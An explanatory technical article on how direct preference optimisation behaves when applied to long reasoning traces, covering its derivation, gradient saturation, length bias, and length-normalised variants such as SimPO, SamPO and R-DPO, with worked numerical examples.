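# Direct preference optimisation on long reasoning traces

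## What is direct preference optimisation, and what is different about a reasoning model?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example has a prompt and two responses, one preferred to the other, and training raises the model's probability of the preferred response relative to the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first trains a separate model to predict human judgements, then uses reinforcement learning to push the language model towards responses that the separate model scores highly. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on continuing film reviews, summarising Reddit posts and writing single replies to a user, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged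 the summaries and chose DPO's over human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF.

A reasoning model writes far more text than any of those tasks call for. Before it answers, it produces a reasoning trace of working, checks and abandoned attempts, often thousands of tokens long. The DPO loss can be applied to this text with the same formula, but whether it still works well depends on how it sums log-probabilities over tokens.

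### How a model scores a sequence

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens before. The probability of a whole response is the product of these, and since a product of thousands of numbers below one is too small to compute with, everyone works with the sum of their logarithms:

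$$\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $|y|$ its number of tokens, and $\pi_\theta$ the model with parameters $\theta$. The sum is the sequence log-likelihood. Computing it takes a single pass of the model over an existing response, without generating any new text, which is a large part of why DPO needs little compute.

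A response's log-likelihood is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, none of which can be positive, so longer responses tend to have lower log-likelihoods. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.8, a 100-token response has a log-likelihood of about −22 and a 10,000-token response about −2,231.

### From preferences to a loss

RLHF and DPO start from the same picture of where preferences come from. Suppose every response has some hidden quality score, its reward $R(x,y)$. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons, turns two such scores into the chance that a judge prefers the first response:

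$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred, and if one response's reward is higher by 2, its chance rises to 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, and the whole derivation relies on this property.

RLHF estimates $R$ with a separate network and then looks for the model that solves

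$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[R(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model that training starts from. The KL divergence measures how far the new model $\pi$ has moved from the reference model, and is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the new model's own responses. The penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward estimate is accurate, and stops it from producing only a handful of high-reward answers. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

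This problem has an exact solution. Put both terms under one average, divide by $-\beta$, and the task becomes to minimise the average of

$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}$$

If the denominator were a probability distribution, this average would itself be a KL divergence, which reaches its minimum of zero exactly when the two distributions coincide. The denominator does not sum to one, but dividing it by its own total $Z(x)$ fixes that and leaves the minimiser unchanged. The best model is therefore the reference model reweighted by reward:

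$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

As a recipe this is useless, because $Z(x)$, the partition function, runs over every possible response. But one can take logarithms and solve for the reward instead:

$$R(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

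Now substitute this into Bradley–Terry. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, and the subtraction removes it. What remains contains only quantities that a computer can calculate. Put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$, and ask for the parameters that make the observed preferences most probable. With $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the result is the DPO loss:

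$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(m)\big],\qquad m=\beta\,\big(\ell(y_w)-\ell(y_l)\big),\qquad \ell(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The log-ratio $\ell(y)$ compares the model in training with the reference model on one response. Rafailov and colleagues call $\beta$ times the log-ratio the implicit reward. The margin $m$ is the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards.

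Dropping $Z(x)$ loses no information, because two reward functions whose difference depends only on the prompt predict the same preferences and have the same optimal model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that each family of reward functions related in this way has a model that expresses it, as long as the reference model gives every response a probability above zero.

The derivation treats a response as a single object with a single reward, whether it is a three-word reply or a forty-page trace. Individual tokens appear only when we compute the log-ratio as a sum over them.

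### What one training step does

The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\,\ell(y_w)-\nabla_\theta\,\ell(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The reference model is frozen, so the gradient of a log-ratio is just the gradient of the response's log-likelihood under the model in training. Training steps go against the gradient of the loss, so the first term in the inner bracket raises the probability of each token in the chosen response and the second lowers it for each token in the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is a single weight between 0 and 1 for the whole pair. It is near 1 when the model ranks the rejected response above the chosen one, one half when the margin is zero, and near 0 when the model ranks the chosen response higher by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could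 make the model degenerate.

The loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected responses. Lambert points out in *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training that the loss can fall even when the chosen response becomes less probable, as long as the rejected one loses more probability.

A toy pair makes the sizes concrete. The prompt asks for 7 × 8, the chosen response is "It is 56" and the rejected one "It is 54". Treat each word as one token and suppose the probabilities are these:

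| Token | Reference model | Model after some training |
|---|---|---|
| "It" (both responses) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "is" (both responses) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| "56" (chosen) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| "54" (rejected) | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The chosen response's log-likelihood rises from log(0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4) = −1.71 to −1.31, a log-ratio of +0.41. The rejected response's log-likelihood falls from −2.41 to −3.10, a log-ratio of −0.69. With β = 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, the margin is 0.1 × (0.41 + 0.69) = 0.11. Before training, the model and the reference were identical, so the margin was 0, the loss was log 2 = 0.693 and the weight was 0.5. With the margin at 0.11, the loss is 0.640 and the weight is 0.47.

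The model has gone from favouring 56 by two to one to favouring it by six to one, but the pair's weight in the gradient has barely fallen. For the weight to fall to 0.1, the margin must reach 2.2, which at this β requires a gap of 22 between the log-ratios. The ratio of the two probabilities would have to change by a factor of about 3.5 billion. The chosen response began at a probability of 0.18, which can grow by a factor of 5.6 at most, so nearly all of the change would have to come from making "It is 54" extremely improbable. How fast a pair's weight falls therefore depends on β and on how far the responses' log-ratios can move. Rafailov and colleagues raised β to 0.5 for summaries. Such values suit log-ratios summed over short texts, and methods that divide by the number of tokens need very different ones.

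The words "It is" have no net effect here because both responses contain them after the same prefix, so the upward and downward pushes cancel. The net effect starts at the first token where the responses differ. After that token the prefixes differ too, so even identical words no longer cancel exactly. Two traces sampled separately will usually differ within a sentence or so, so training pushes on thousands of tokens in each.

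### The parts of a reasoning trajectory

In *Lecture 5* of the same course, Lambert gives a small example of a reasoning model's output. Asked for the sum of all primes below 20, the model first tests the small numbers one by one, then keeps a running total until it reaches 77. This part is the trace, $r$. The model then gives a one-line answer, $y$, with 77 in a box.

Special markers separate the trace from the answer, and they differ between model families. Qwen3-14B puts the trace between an opening and a closing think tag, while gpt-oss-20b writes it in a channel labelled "analysis" and then switches to one labelled "final" (*Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, 2026). By the end of 2025, some models could also call tools while thinking. For these models, a trajectory is everything from the first token of the trace to the last token of the answer, including tool calls and their outputs. The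 model did not write the tool outputs, so training code generally leaves them out of the loss, as Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes for its supervised stage.

For a trajectory without tools the log-likelihood splits cleanly in two:

$$\log\pi_\theta(r,y\mid x)=\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x)+\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,r)$$

The trace is usually much longer than the answer. If the trace has 14,000 tokens and the answer has 300, about 98% of the terms in the sum come from the trace.

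Trace length depends on the model, the task and the effort setting, and published figures span more than two orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* reports that switching on extended thinking multiplied the output of Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 10 to 20. *TRACE* (2026), a study of how to evaluate reasoning text, reports mean traces from 503 tokens for gpt-oss-120b to 5,199 for QwQ-32B. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 2,773 tokens in one of the study's experiments and 3,903 in another. Responses averaged 14,628 tokens, under a cap of about 32,000, in the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3, a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025).

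The longest token counts come from *OEIS-Equiv* (Lin and Chen, 2026), which asked three open models, each at its highest effort setting, to prove in the proof language Lean that two programs compute the same sequence. The median completion was 60,800 tokens for MiniMax-M3, 78,900 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 114,000 for GLM-5.2. These tasks were very hard (no model proved more than three of the 200), so the figures are closer to an upper limit than to typical lengths.

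### Imitation, reinforcement and the source of the data

Most reasoning models get their behaviour from two kinds of training. The simpler is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the log-likelihood of given responses, token by token, and uses no rejected responses. It is also called distillation when a stronger model generates the responses, including the reasoning traces. Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned their 7-billion-parameter thinking model on about 2.3 million examples, many with traces from QwQ-32B or DeepSeek-R1.

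The other is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes its own responses to a problem and a program checks them. For mathematics, the checker in Olmo 3 tidies up the final answer, compares it with the known one, and returns 1 or 0. For code it runs tests.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common algorithm for turning these rewards into updates. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward. The original version also divides by the group's standard deviation, a step that Ettinger and colleagues leave out. Without that step, if two of eight responses are right, the mean is 0.25, so every token in the two right responses gets a weight of +0.75 and every token in the six wrong ones gets −0.25. If all eight get the same reward, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing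 from the group. GRPO resembles DPO in that both make whole responses more or less likely relative to other responses to the same prompt.

DPO and GRPO differ mainly in where the responses come from. Responses are on-policy if they are sampled from the current version of the model being trained, and off-policy if they come from another model or an earlier version of the same one. GRPO draws fresh samples throughout training, though large systems let the sampling lag slightly behind the updates. DPO usually uses a fixed set of pairs. In the outline that Rafailov and colleagues give, the reference model generates these pairs, so they start on-policy and become off-policy as training changes the model. Many practitioners instead use pairs generated by other models.

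### Why DPO came late to reasoning models

DPO was first widely used to train chat models. According to Lambert, it appeared in May 2023, when many groups outside the large laboratories were struggling to reproduce RLHF. Researchers did not find data and settings that worked until that autumn, when Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 came out and DPO variants began to multiply.

Reasoning models were trained differently. DeepSeek-R1, the open model that set off the wave of reasoning models in January 2025, had no DPO stage. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training on a few thousand worked examples, then reinforcement learning, then SFT on the best of the model's own samples, and then a second round of reinforcement learning. That last round used human preferences through a learned reward model, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since extended to cover R1.

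Ettinger and colleagues observe that most recent thinking models built for capability had skipped preference tuning, which they attribute to its reputation as a tool for matching human values and tastes. They name one exception, SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model that Hugging Face released in July 2025. After SFT, Hugging Face trained it with Anchored Preference Optimization, a variant of DPO, on pairs whose chosen responses came from Qwen3-32B and rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Olmo 3 then used plain DPO on traces from the same two models, between SFT and reinforcement learning, to make the model reason better, whereas DPO was invented for a different purpose and a different kind of text.

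### What a long trace brings into the loss

The obvious difference is that a reasoning model's outputs are longer, and their length also varies widely. In Lin and Chen's Lean experiment, MiniMax-M3's completions ranged from 6,500 tokens to the limit of 131,072 across 200 problems. Two attempts at the same problem probably differ by less, but a preference pair can still easily contain one trace several times as long as the other. GLM-5.2 hit the limit on 71 of the 200 problems, and a trace cut off there may contain no answer to judge. Length is also limited in training. Hugging Face restricted SmolLM3's preference data to 24,000 tokens per example, which was enough for the vast majority of its reasoning examples.

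Good traces also contain bad steps. Suppose the model adding up primes counts 9 as one of them, arrives at 86, then writes that 9 is 3 × 3 and corrects the total to 77. Because the answer is right, the trace may well become the chosen half of a pair. DPO then pushes up the probability of the tokens in both the mistake and the correction. The two may belong together, since a model cannot learn to recover from errors that are absent from its training data. Similarly, if a rejected trace is sound until a slip in its final addition, DPO pushes down the probability of its sound steps too.

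The labels seldom help resolve this, because they often concern only the answer. A verifier for mathematics checks the final number. The evaluation code for Olmo 3 removes the trace before it scores a response. In SmolLM3's pairs, the larger model's response counts as the better one by default, and neither the trace nor the answer is checked. A correct answer is also weak evidence that the reasoning was correct. Lin and Chen note that a model can misread a program and still predict its output correctly if the misreading doesn't change the result. A pair of trajectories with 14,000 tokens each therefore provides only one bit of preference information, which the loss applies across all the tokens.

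## What happens when log-likelihoods are summed over thousands of tokens?

The DPO margin sums one small log-ratio per token, so its size depends on the number of tokens as well as on how much the model has changed. On long traces, a tiny change to the model can therefore give a pair a huge margin, after which the pair stops contributing to training. If one trace is much longer than the other, the sum can also rank the two by length, even when the per-token changes would rank them the opposite way.

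In this section, $y_w$ and $y_l$ are whole trajectories, each including the trace and the answer. Log-likelihoods are in nats (natural-log units), so a difference of 1 nat is a factor of 2.72 in probability.

### Saturation

Suppose training has raised the log-probability of each token in the chosen response by 0.01 on average and lowered that of each token in the rejected response by the same amount, a change of about 1% in each token's probability. For ordinary answers of 200 tokens each, the log-ratios are +2 and −2, and at β = 0.1 the margin is 0.4. The pair's weight in the gradient, $\sigma(-m)$, is then 0.40, a little below its initial 0.5.

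If the per-token changes stay at 1% but the responses are reasoning traces, with 4,000 tokens in the chosen one and 12,000 in the rejected one, the log-ratios become +40 and −120. The margin is then 16 and the weight is about 10⁻⁷, so the pair has almost no effect on training.

*Online DPO* (2024) shows that the DPO gradient weight is at most $1/(1+e^{\beta G})$ once the gap between the two log-ratios is at least $G$. At β = 0.1, the weight falls to 1% when the gap is 46 nats. Two 200-token answers reach that gap when their tokens have moved by 0.115 nats each, while the two reasoning traces reach it at only 0.003 nats per token.

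This result is consistent with the derivation of DPO. A gap of 160 nats means that the odds between these two trajectories have changed by a factor of about 10⁶⁹, and at β = 0.1 the Bradley–Terry model gives the preference a probability of almost 1. But the aim of training a reasoning model is to change habits that carry over to new problems, not to make it reproduce or avoid one particular 12,000-token text. A 1% shift in token probabilities may well be too small to change those habits.

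Saturation also affects long pairs sooner than short ones, so later training updates come mainly from the short pairs. If the model ranks a long pair the wrong way round, however, a margin of −16 gives it a weight of almost exactly 1. The weights of long pairs therefore tend towards 0 or 1, and random differences between sampled traces, which also add up over tokens, can help determine which.

### Length bias

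In another example with the same two lengths, the chosen trace has gained 0.002 nats on each of its 4,000 tokens, for a total of 8 nats, and the rejected trace has gained 0.001 nats on each of its 12,000 tokens, for a total of 12. The chosen trace has gained twice as much per token, but the margin is 0.1 × (8 − 12) = −0.4, so the pair is misranked under the loss and its weight is 0.60.

Summing over tokens magnifies the average per-token change more for the longer response, whether that change is an increase or a decrease. Suppose the chosen trace has 4,000 tokens and the rejected trace has 12,000, and their log-probabilities have fallen by an average of 0.002 and 0.001 per token, respectively. The log-ratios are then −8 and −12, and with β = 0.1 the margin is +0.4. The margin favours the chosen trace, even though it lost more per token, because the rejected trace's loss is summed over three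 times as many tokens.

The first evidence that DPO has a problem with length came from the models' output. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two sets of human preferences. Chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in the dialogue set, and 37.9 and 35.2 in the set of Reddit summaries. Although these differences were small, the models trained with DPO gave answers about twice as long as those in the data, and lower values of β led to longer answers.

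Judges' preference for longer responses could explain part of this. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that summing log-likelihoods over tokens explains another part. It says that DPO overestimates the margin when the chosen response is longer, underestimates it when the chosen response is shorter, and takes more gradient from the overestimated pairs. The last claim needs qualification, because a larger margin lowers a pair's weight, although that weight multiplies more token gradients when the responses are longer. Early in training, every pair has a weight near 0.5, so longer responses dominate the update. Later, saturation lowers the weight of pairs with large margins, which counteracts this effect.

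The effect on output length also varies between models. Lu and colleagues found that DPO lengthened the answers of Tülu 2 13B from 262 tokens to 372, but those of Llama 3 8B Instruct only from 421 to 422. They attributed the second result to Llama 3's thorough earlier preference training.

### Ways to take length out of the margin

The most direct remedy is to replace each summed log-ratio with its mean. Length-normalised DPO keeps the logistic loss and changes the margin to

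$$m_{\mathrm{norm}}=\beta\left(\frac{\ell(y_w)}{|y_w|}-\frac{\ell(y_l)}{|y_l|}\right)$$

and the gradient becomes

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-m_{\mathrm{norm}})\Big(\frac{1}{|y_w|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{1}{|y_l|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big)\Big]$$

With length normalisation, the margin in the length-bias example is β × (0.002 − 0.001), so the chosen trace leads, as it should. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an earlier family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, tested DPO, SimPO and length-normalised DPO, and found that only length-normalised DPO beat the starting checkpoint overall. *Limite 1B* (2026) adopts the same loss, explaining that a summed margin grows with the number of tokens and so partly reflects length.

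SimPO also uses means, and removes the reference model as well. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, define the margin as

$$m_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma$$

SimPO's gradient has the same form as that of length-normalised DPO, with $m_{\mathrm{SimPO}}$ in the weight. SimPO needs length normalisation because it has no reference model. At an average log-probability of −0.3 per token, the summed log-likelihood of a 12,000-token trace would be 2,400 nats below that of a 4,000-token trace before any training. DPO removes this gap by subtracting the reference log-likelihoods. When Meng and colleagues removed the division by length from SimPO, the model's responses became longer and worse.

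"SimPO: Simple Preference Optimization with a Reference-Free Reward" argues for dropping the reference model because it plays no part in generation. After ordinary DPO training, the chosen response had a higher average log-likelihood than the rejected one in only about half of the training pairs, because the DPO loss ranks responses by the log-ratio between the trained model and the reference model, not by likelihood alone.

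The constant $\gamma$ is a target margin. The pair's weight stays above one half until the gap in average log-likelihood reaches $\gamma/\beta$, which is half a nat per token at β = 2 and γ = 1. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) shows that the push on a single chosen token's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) equals the product of $\beta/|y_w|$, the pair's weight, and one minus the token's probability. This push does not depend on whether the text is factually right.

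For reasoning traces, a gap of half a nat per token between chosen and rejected is large. If both traces start at an average log-likelihood of −0.3 per token, the chosen one can rise by at most 0.3, so the rejected one must fall by at least 0.2. Over 12,000 tokens, that is a drop of at least 2,400 nats, and SimPO has no KL term to limit it. Meng and colleagues still report that the KL divergence stayed low in their runs, which they credit to a small learning rate, varied data and the general robustness of language models.

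SimPO's results are mixed. Its inventors measured gains over DPO of up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.5 on Arena-Hard, both chat benchmarks. When Lu and colleagues reran it, SimPO beat DPO on Llama 3 8B, but with Tülu 2 13B, accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems fell from 40.6% to 29.6%. On the dialogue data, a smaller model trained with SimPO wrote replies averaging 15 tokens.

R-DPO starts from the reinforcement learning problem instead of the margin. Park and colleagues subtract a charge for length from the reward and maximise $\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)-\alpha|y|]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The steps that lead to DPO then give

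$$R(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)+\alpha|y|$$

and, after the subtraction, the margin

$$m_{\mathrm{R}}=\beta\big(\ell(y_w)-\ell(y_l)\big)+\alpha\big(|y_w|-|y_l|\big)$$

The length penalty leaves the direction of each pair's gradient the same as in DPO and changes only its weight, which goes down if the chosen response is longer than the rejected one and up if it is shorter. Park and colleagues therefore compare the penalty to a separate learning rate for each example. With the penalty, low-β models matched the average answer length of unpenalised models at β = 0.5. At that length, their win rates were nearly 20% better on dialogue and nearly 15% better on summaries.

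R-DPO keeps the exact link to a KL-regularised problem. It corrects for judges' preference for longer answers but does not change the summed log-ratios, so pairs still saturate. The useful value of α, the length-penalty coefficient, also depends on the scale of the lengths. Park and colleagues used 0.01 on dialogue, where answers averaged under 80 tokens. For two traces that differ by 8,000 tokens, the same α shifts the margin by 80, which overwhelms the other terms.

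SamPO equalises the number of terms. For each pair, Lu and colleagues take the length of the shorter response and draw that many tokens at random from each response:

$$m_{\mathrm{Sam}}=\beta\Big(\sum_{t\in S_w}\ell_t(y_w)-\sum_{t\in S_l}\ell_t(y_l)\Big),\qquad |S_w|=|S_l|=\min(|y_w|,|y_l|)$$

where $\ell_t$ is the log-ratio of one token. The shorter response keeps all its tokens and the longer one loses a random part. The gradient has DPO's form, with sums over the sampled tokens only:

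$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-m_{\mathrm{Sam}})\Big(\sum_{t\in S_w}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t})-\sum_{t\in S_l}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{l,t}\mid x,y_{l,<t})\Big)\Big]$$

On average, the margin equals β times the shorter length times the difference in means. This removes the length bias, but the margin still grows with length.

In both worked pairs, the chosen trace has 4,000 tokens and the rejected trace has 12,000. The per-token changes in the first pair are +0.01 for the chosen trace and −0.01 for the rejected one. In the second pair they are +0.002 and +0.001. The SamPO figures are averages over the random draw.

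| Loss | Margin, first pair | Weight, first pair | Margin, second pair | Weight, second pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 16 | 0.0000001 | −0.4 | 0.60 |
| DPO, β = 0.01 | 1.6 | 0.17 | −0.04 | 0.51 |
| R-DPO, β = 0.1, α = 0.0001 | 15.2 | 0.0000003 | −1.2 | 0.77 |
| SamPO, β = 0.1 | 8 | 0.0003 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Length-normalised DPO, β = 5 | 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.005 | 0.50 |

Lowering β removes the saturation but doesn't correct the sign. SamPO corrects the sign, but most of the saturation remains. Only averaging the log-likelihoods over tokens fixes both problems, because it keeps every weight close to one half.

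*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) rewrites the likelihood to separate out the effect of verbosity, and reports better results with outputs 10–40% shorter.

### The SamPO experiment

The clearest demonstration of length bias dates from 2024 and uses chat data. Lu and colleagues selected two subsets of 27,000 preference pairs, by length alone, from the roughly 61,000 in UltraFeedback. The chosen response was always longer than the rejected one in the "long" subset and always shorter in the "short" subset. They trained Tülu 2 13B on each subset and on the full set, once with DPO and once with SamPO, and averaged the scores on five benchmarks. Before this training, the model averaged 49.7.

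| Training data | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response longer | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Chosen response shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| All pairs | 52.0 | 52.8 |

With shorter chosen responses, DPO lowered the score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 37.2 to 6.0. SamPO used the same pairs and avoided the collapse, which points to how DPO's loss handles length as the cause. Comparing the DPO results on the two subsets would be weak evidence by itself, because the subsets may differ in content as well as length.

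However, training with SamPO on the 27,000 comparisons in the short subset didn't improve the model's score on these benchmarks, which stayed at 49.7.

Lu and colleagues also tried averaging on the full set, multiplying the difference in means by the average length of the two responses to keep the familiar scale. This scored slightly below SamPO in their main comparison (52.4 against 53.0) and clearly below it on a chat benchmark that controls for length (14.5 against 17.6). They suggest that averaging flattens out useful variation between tokens. Their closest test of reasoning was a human evaluation of a 72-billion-parameter model. Annotators accepted 83.6% of its answers to logic and mathematics questions after SamPO, 73.3% after DPO and 69.5% before either. The benchmark answers were a few hundred tokens long, so the results establish the bias but don't show how well SamPO works on traces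 fifty times that length.

### IPO, KTO and ORPO

Three more relatives of DPO often appear as options in training libraries, and length affects each of them differently.

IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared one, $\big(\ell(y_w)-\ell(y_l)-\tfrac{1}{2\tau}\big)^2$, which sets a fixed target for the gap between the log-ratios and penalises overshooting it. At τ = 0.1 the target is 5 nats. That is a change of about 0.0125 nats per token for two 200-token answers, and about 0.0003 for the pair of traces. With summed log-ratios, IPO would therefore barely change the model's token probabilities on long traces unless τ were much smaller.

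KTO learns from single responses labelled good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs. It minimises $-\lambda_w\,\sigma(\beta\ell(y)-z)$ for a good response and $-\lambda_l\,\sigma(z-\beta\ell(y))$ for a bad one. The baseline $z$ is β times an estimate of the KL divergence from the reference model, and the two λs set the balance between good and bad examples. The logistic function is flat at both ends, which matters for long traces. At β = 0.1 and with a baseline of zero, a good trace that has gained 100 nats has a gradient weight of about 0.00005, and so does a good trace that has lost 100 nats. DPO gives a badly misranked pair its full weight, whereas KTO can give almost no weight to a good trace that has become much less likely.

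ORPO combines preference training with imitation and has no reference model. It turns the average log-likelihood into a typical per-token probability, $p=\exp\big(\tfrac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big)$. The loss adds an imitation term for the chosen response, $-\log p(y_w)$, to a logistic term that compares the log-odds $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ of the two responses.

| Method | Sum or mean over tokens | Reference model | Behaviour on long sequences |
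|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Sum | Yes | Pairs saturate after tiny per-token changes; unequal lengths distort the ranking |
| IPO | Sum | Yes | A fixed target in nats allows less change per token as length grows |
| KTO | Sum | Yes | Examples fade out at both extremes, including those the model has wrong |
| ORPO | Mean | No | The scale stays stable; each token of a longer response counts for less |
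| SimPO | Mean | No | The scale stays stable; the target margin can imply thousands of nats of change |

The entries for IPO and KTO follow the formulas that Meng and colleagues list, which sum the log-ratios. An implementation that averages them would behave differently.

### Why β is 0.1 in one report and 5 in another

The logistic function distinguishes between pairs only when their margins are within a few units of zero. β scales the log-ratios into that range, so its useful size depends on whether the log-ratios are summed or averaged over tokens. On answers of a few hundred tokens, summed log-ratios can differ by tens of nats, and a β between 0.01 and 0.1 scales that difference to a margin of about one. Means differ by hundredths or tenths of a nat, so β has to be several units.

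When both responses have the same length $|y|$, length-normalised DPO with coefficient β has exactly the same loss as ordinary DPO with coefficient $\beta/|y|$. A normalised β of 5 is therefore equivalent to a summed β of 0.1 at 50 tokens, 0.01 at 500 tokens and 0.00125 at 4,000. A value chosen for one convention can be far too large or too small for the other. With β = 5 on sums, the 200-token answers from the start of this section would have a margin of 20 and contribute almost no gradient. With β = 0.1 on means, their margin would be 0.002.

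Published values of β differ between methods that sum log-likelihoods and methods that average them over tokens. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) reports a β of 0.1, the usual value for sums, on examples shorter than 8,192 tokens. The recommended range for SimPO is 2.0 to 2.5, and *Tulu 3* and *Limite 1B* both use 5.

Olmo 3 averages log-ratios over tokens rather than summing them. In their appendix on preference tuning, Ettinger and colleagues give a length-normalised loss that divides each log-ratio by the length of its own response, with β = 5. Olmo 3's preference stage is usually just called DPO, but its loss is not the original DPO loss. The same length-normalised loss is the default in Ai2's public training code, according to its documentation page, *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*.

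*Tulu 3* had already used a β of 5, on training examples of at most 2,048 tokens. Olmo 3's thinking models kept that value with limits of 16,000 tokens at 7 billion parameters and 8,000 at 32 billion. Ettinger and colleagues searched over the learning rate and the amount of data and kept the other settings fixed. They settled on learning rates of 8 × 10⁻⁸ and 7 × 10⁻⁸, compared with 10⁻⁶ for their 7-billion-parameter model without a thinking trace. Olmo 3 is good evidence that the normalised loss can work on long traces, but they didn't report whether it works better there than a summed loss with a suitably small β.

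### What normalisation gives up

Dividing by length breaks the derivation that justified DPO. Length-normalised DPO fits a reward of the form $R(x,y)=\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+c(x)$, where $c(x)$ cancels between the two responses. Solving for the model gives

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{|y|\,\big(R(x,y)-c(x)\big)}{\beta}\Big)$$

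with $c(x)$ set so that the probabilities sum to one. This is the answer to a different KL-regularised problem, in which the reward is the quality score, less a threshold, multiplied by the length of the response. A long response just above the threshold gains enormously, and a long one just below it all but disappears. It is hard to think of a reason for wanting that objective.

A more practical problem with length normalisation is that the loss keeps pushing the two responses' log-ratios apart for much longer. Suppose judges prefer one response 88% of the time, which corresponds to a margin of 2. DPO at β = 0.1 reaches this margin when the log-ratios are 20 nats apart. Length-normalised DPO at β = 5 needs a difference of 0.4 nats per token, or 1,600 nats for two traces of 4,000 tokens each. Something else has to stop training long before that. In Olmo 3 it was presumably the tiny learning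 rate and the single pass over the data. Ettinger and colleagues found that performance improved up to a point, which differed between tasks, and that further training then reduced it.

Because the margins stay so small, the weights stay close to 0.5 throughout. The loss therefore weights pairs about equally, whether or not the model already ranks them well. Rafailov and colleagues had warned that DPO without its weighting could make a model degenerate, and length-normalised DPO on long traces is close to this unweighted version. Perhaps the model avoids degenerating because it changes so little.

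Length normalisation also redistributes the gradient among tokens. In a batch with a 500-token response and a 10,000-token one, each token in the shorter response gets 20 times the weight of a token in the longer one. This weights the two responses equally overall, which is defensible when there is one label per response. But the model then learns less from each token of a long trace, which may be long because the problem was hard.

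Dividing each log-likelihood by its length also changes the balance within a pair. If the chosen trace has 4,000 tokens and the rejected one has 12,000, training pushes each chosen token up three times as hard as it pushes each rejected token down. The pushes on an opening that both traces share therefore no longer cancel. Training makes that opening more probable if the chosen trace is shorter and less probable if it is longer. This effect should usually be minor, but it would matter for pairs built with a long shared opening.

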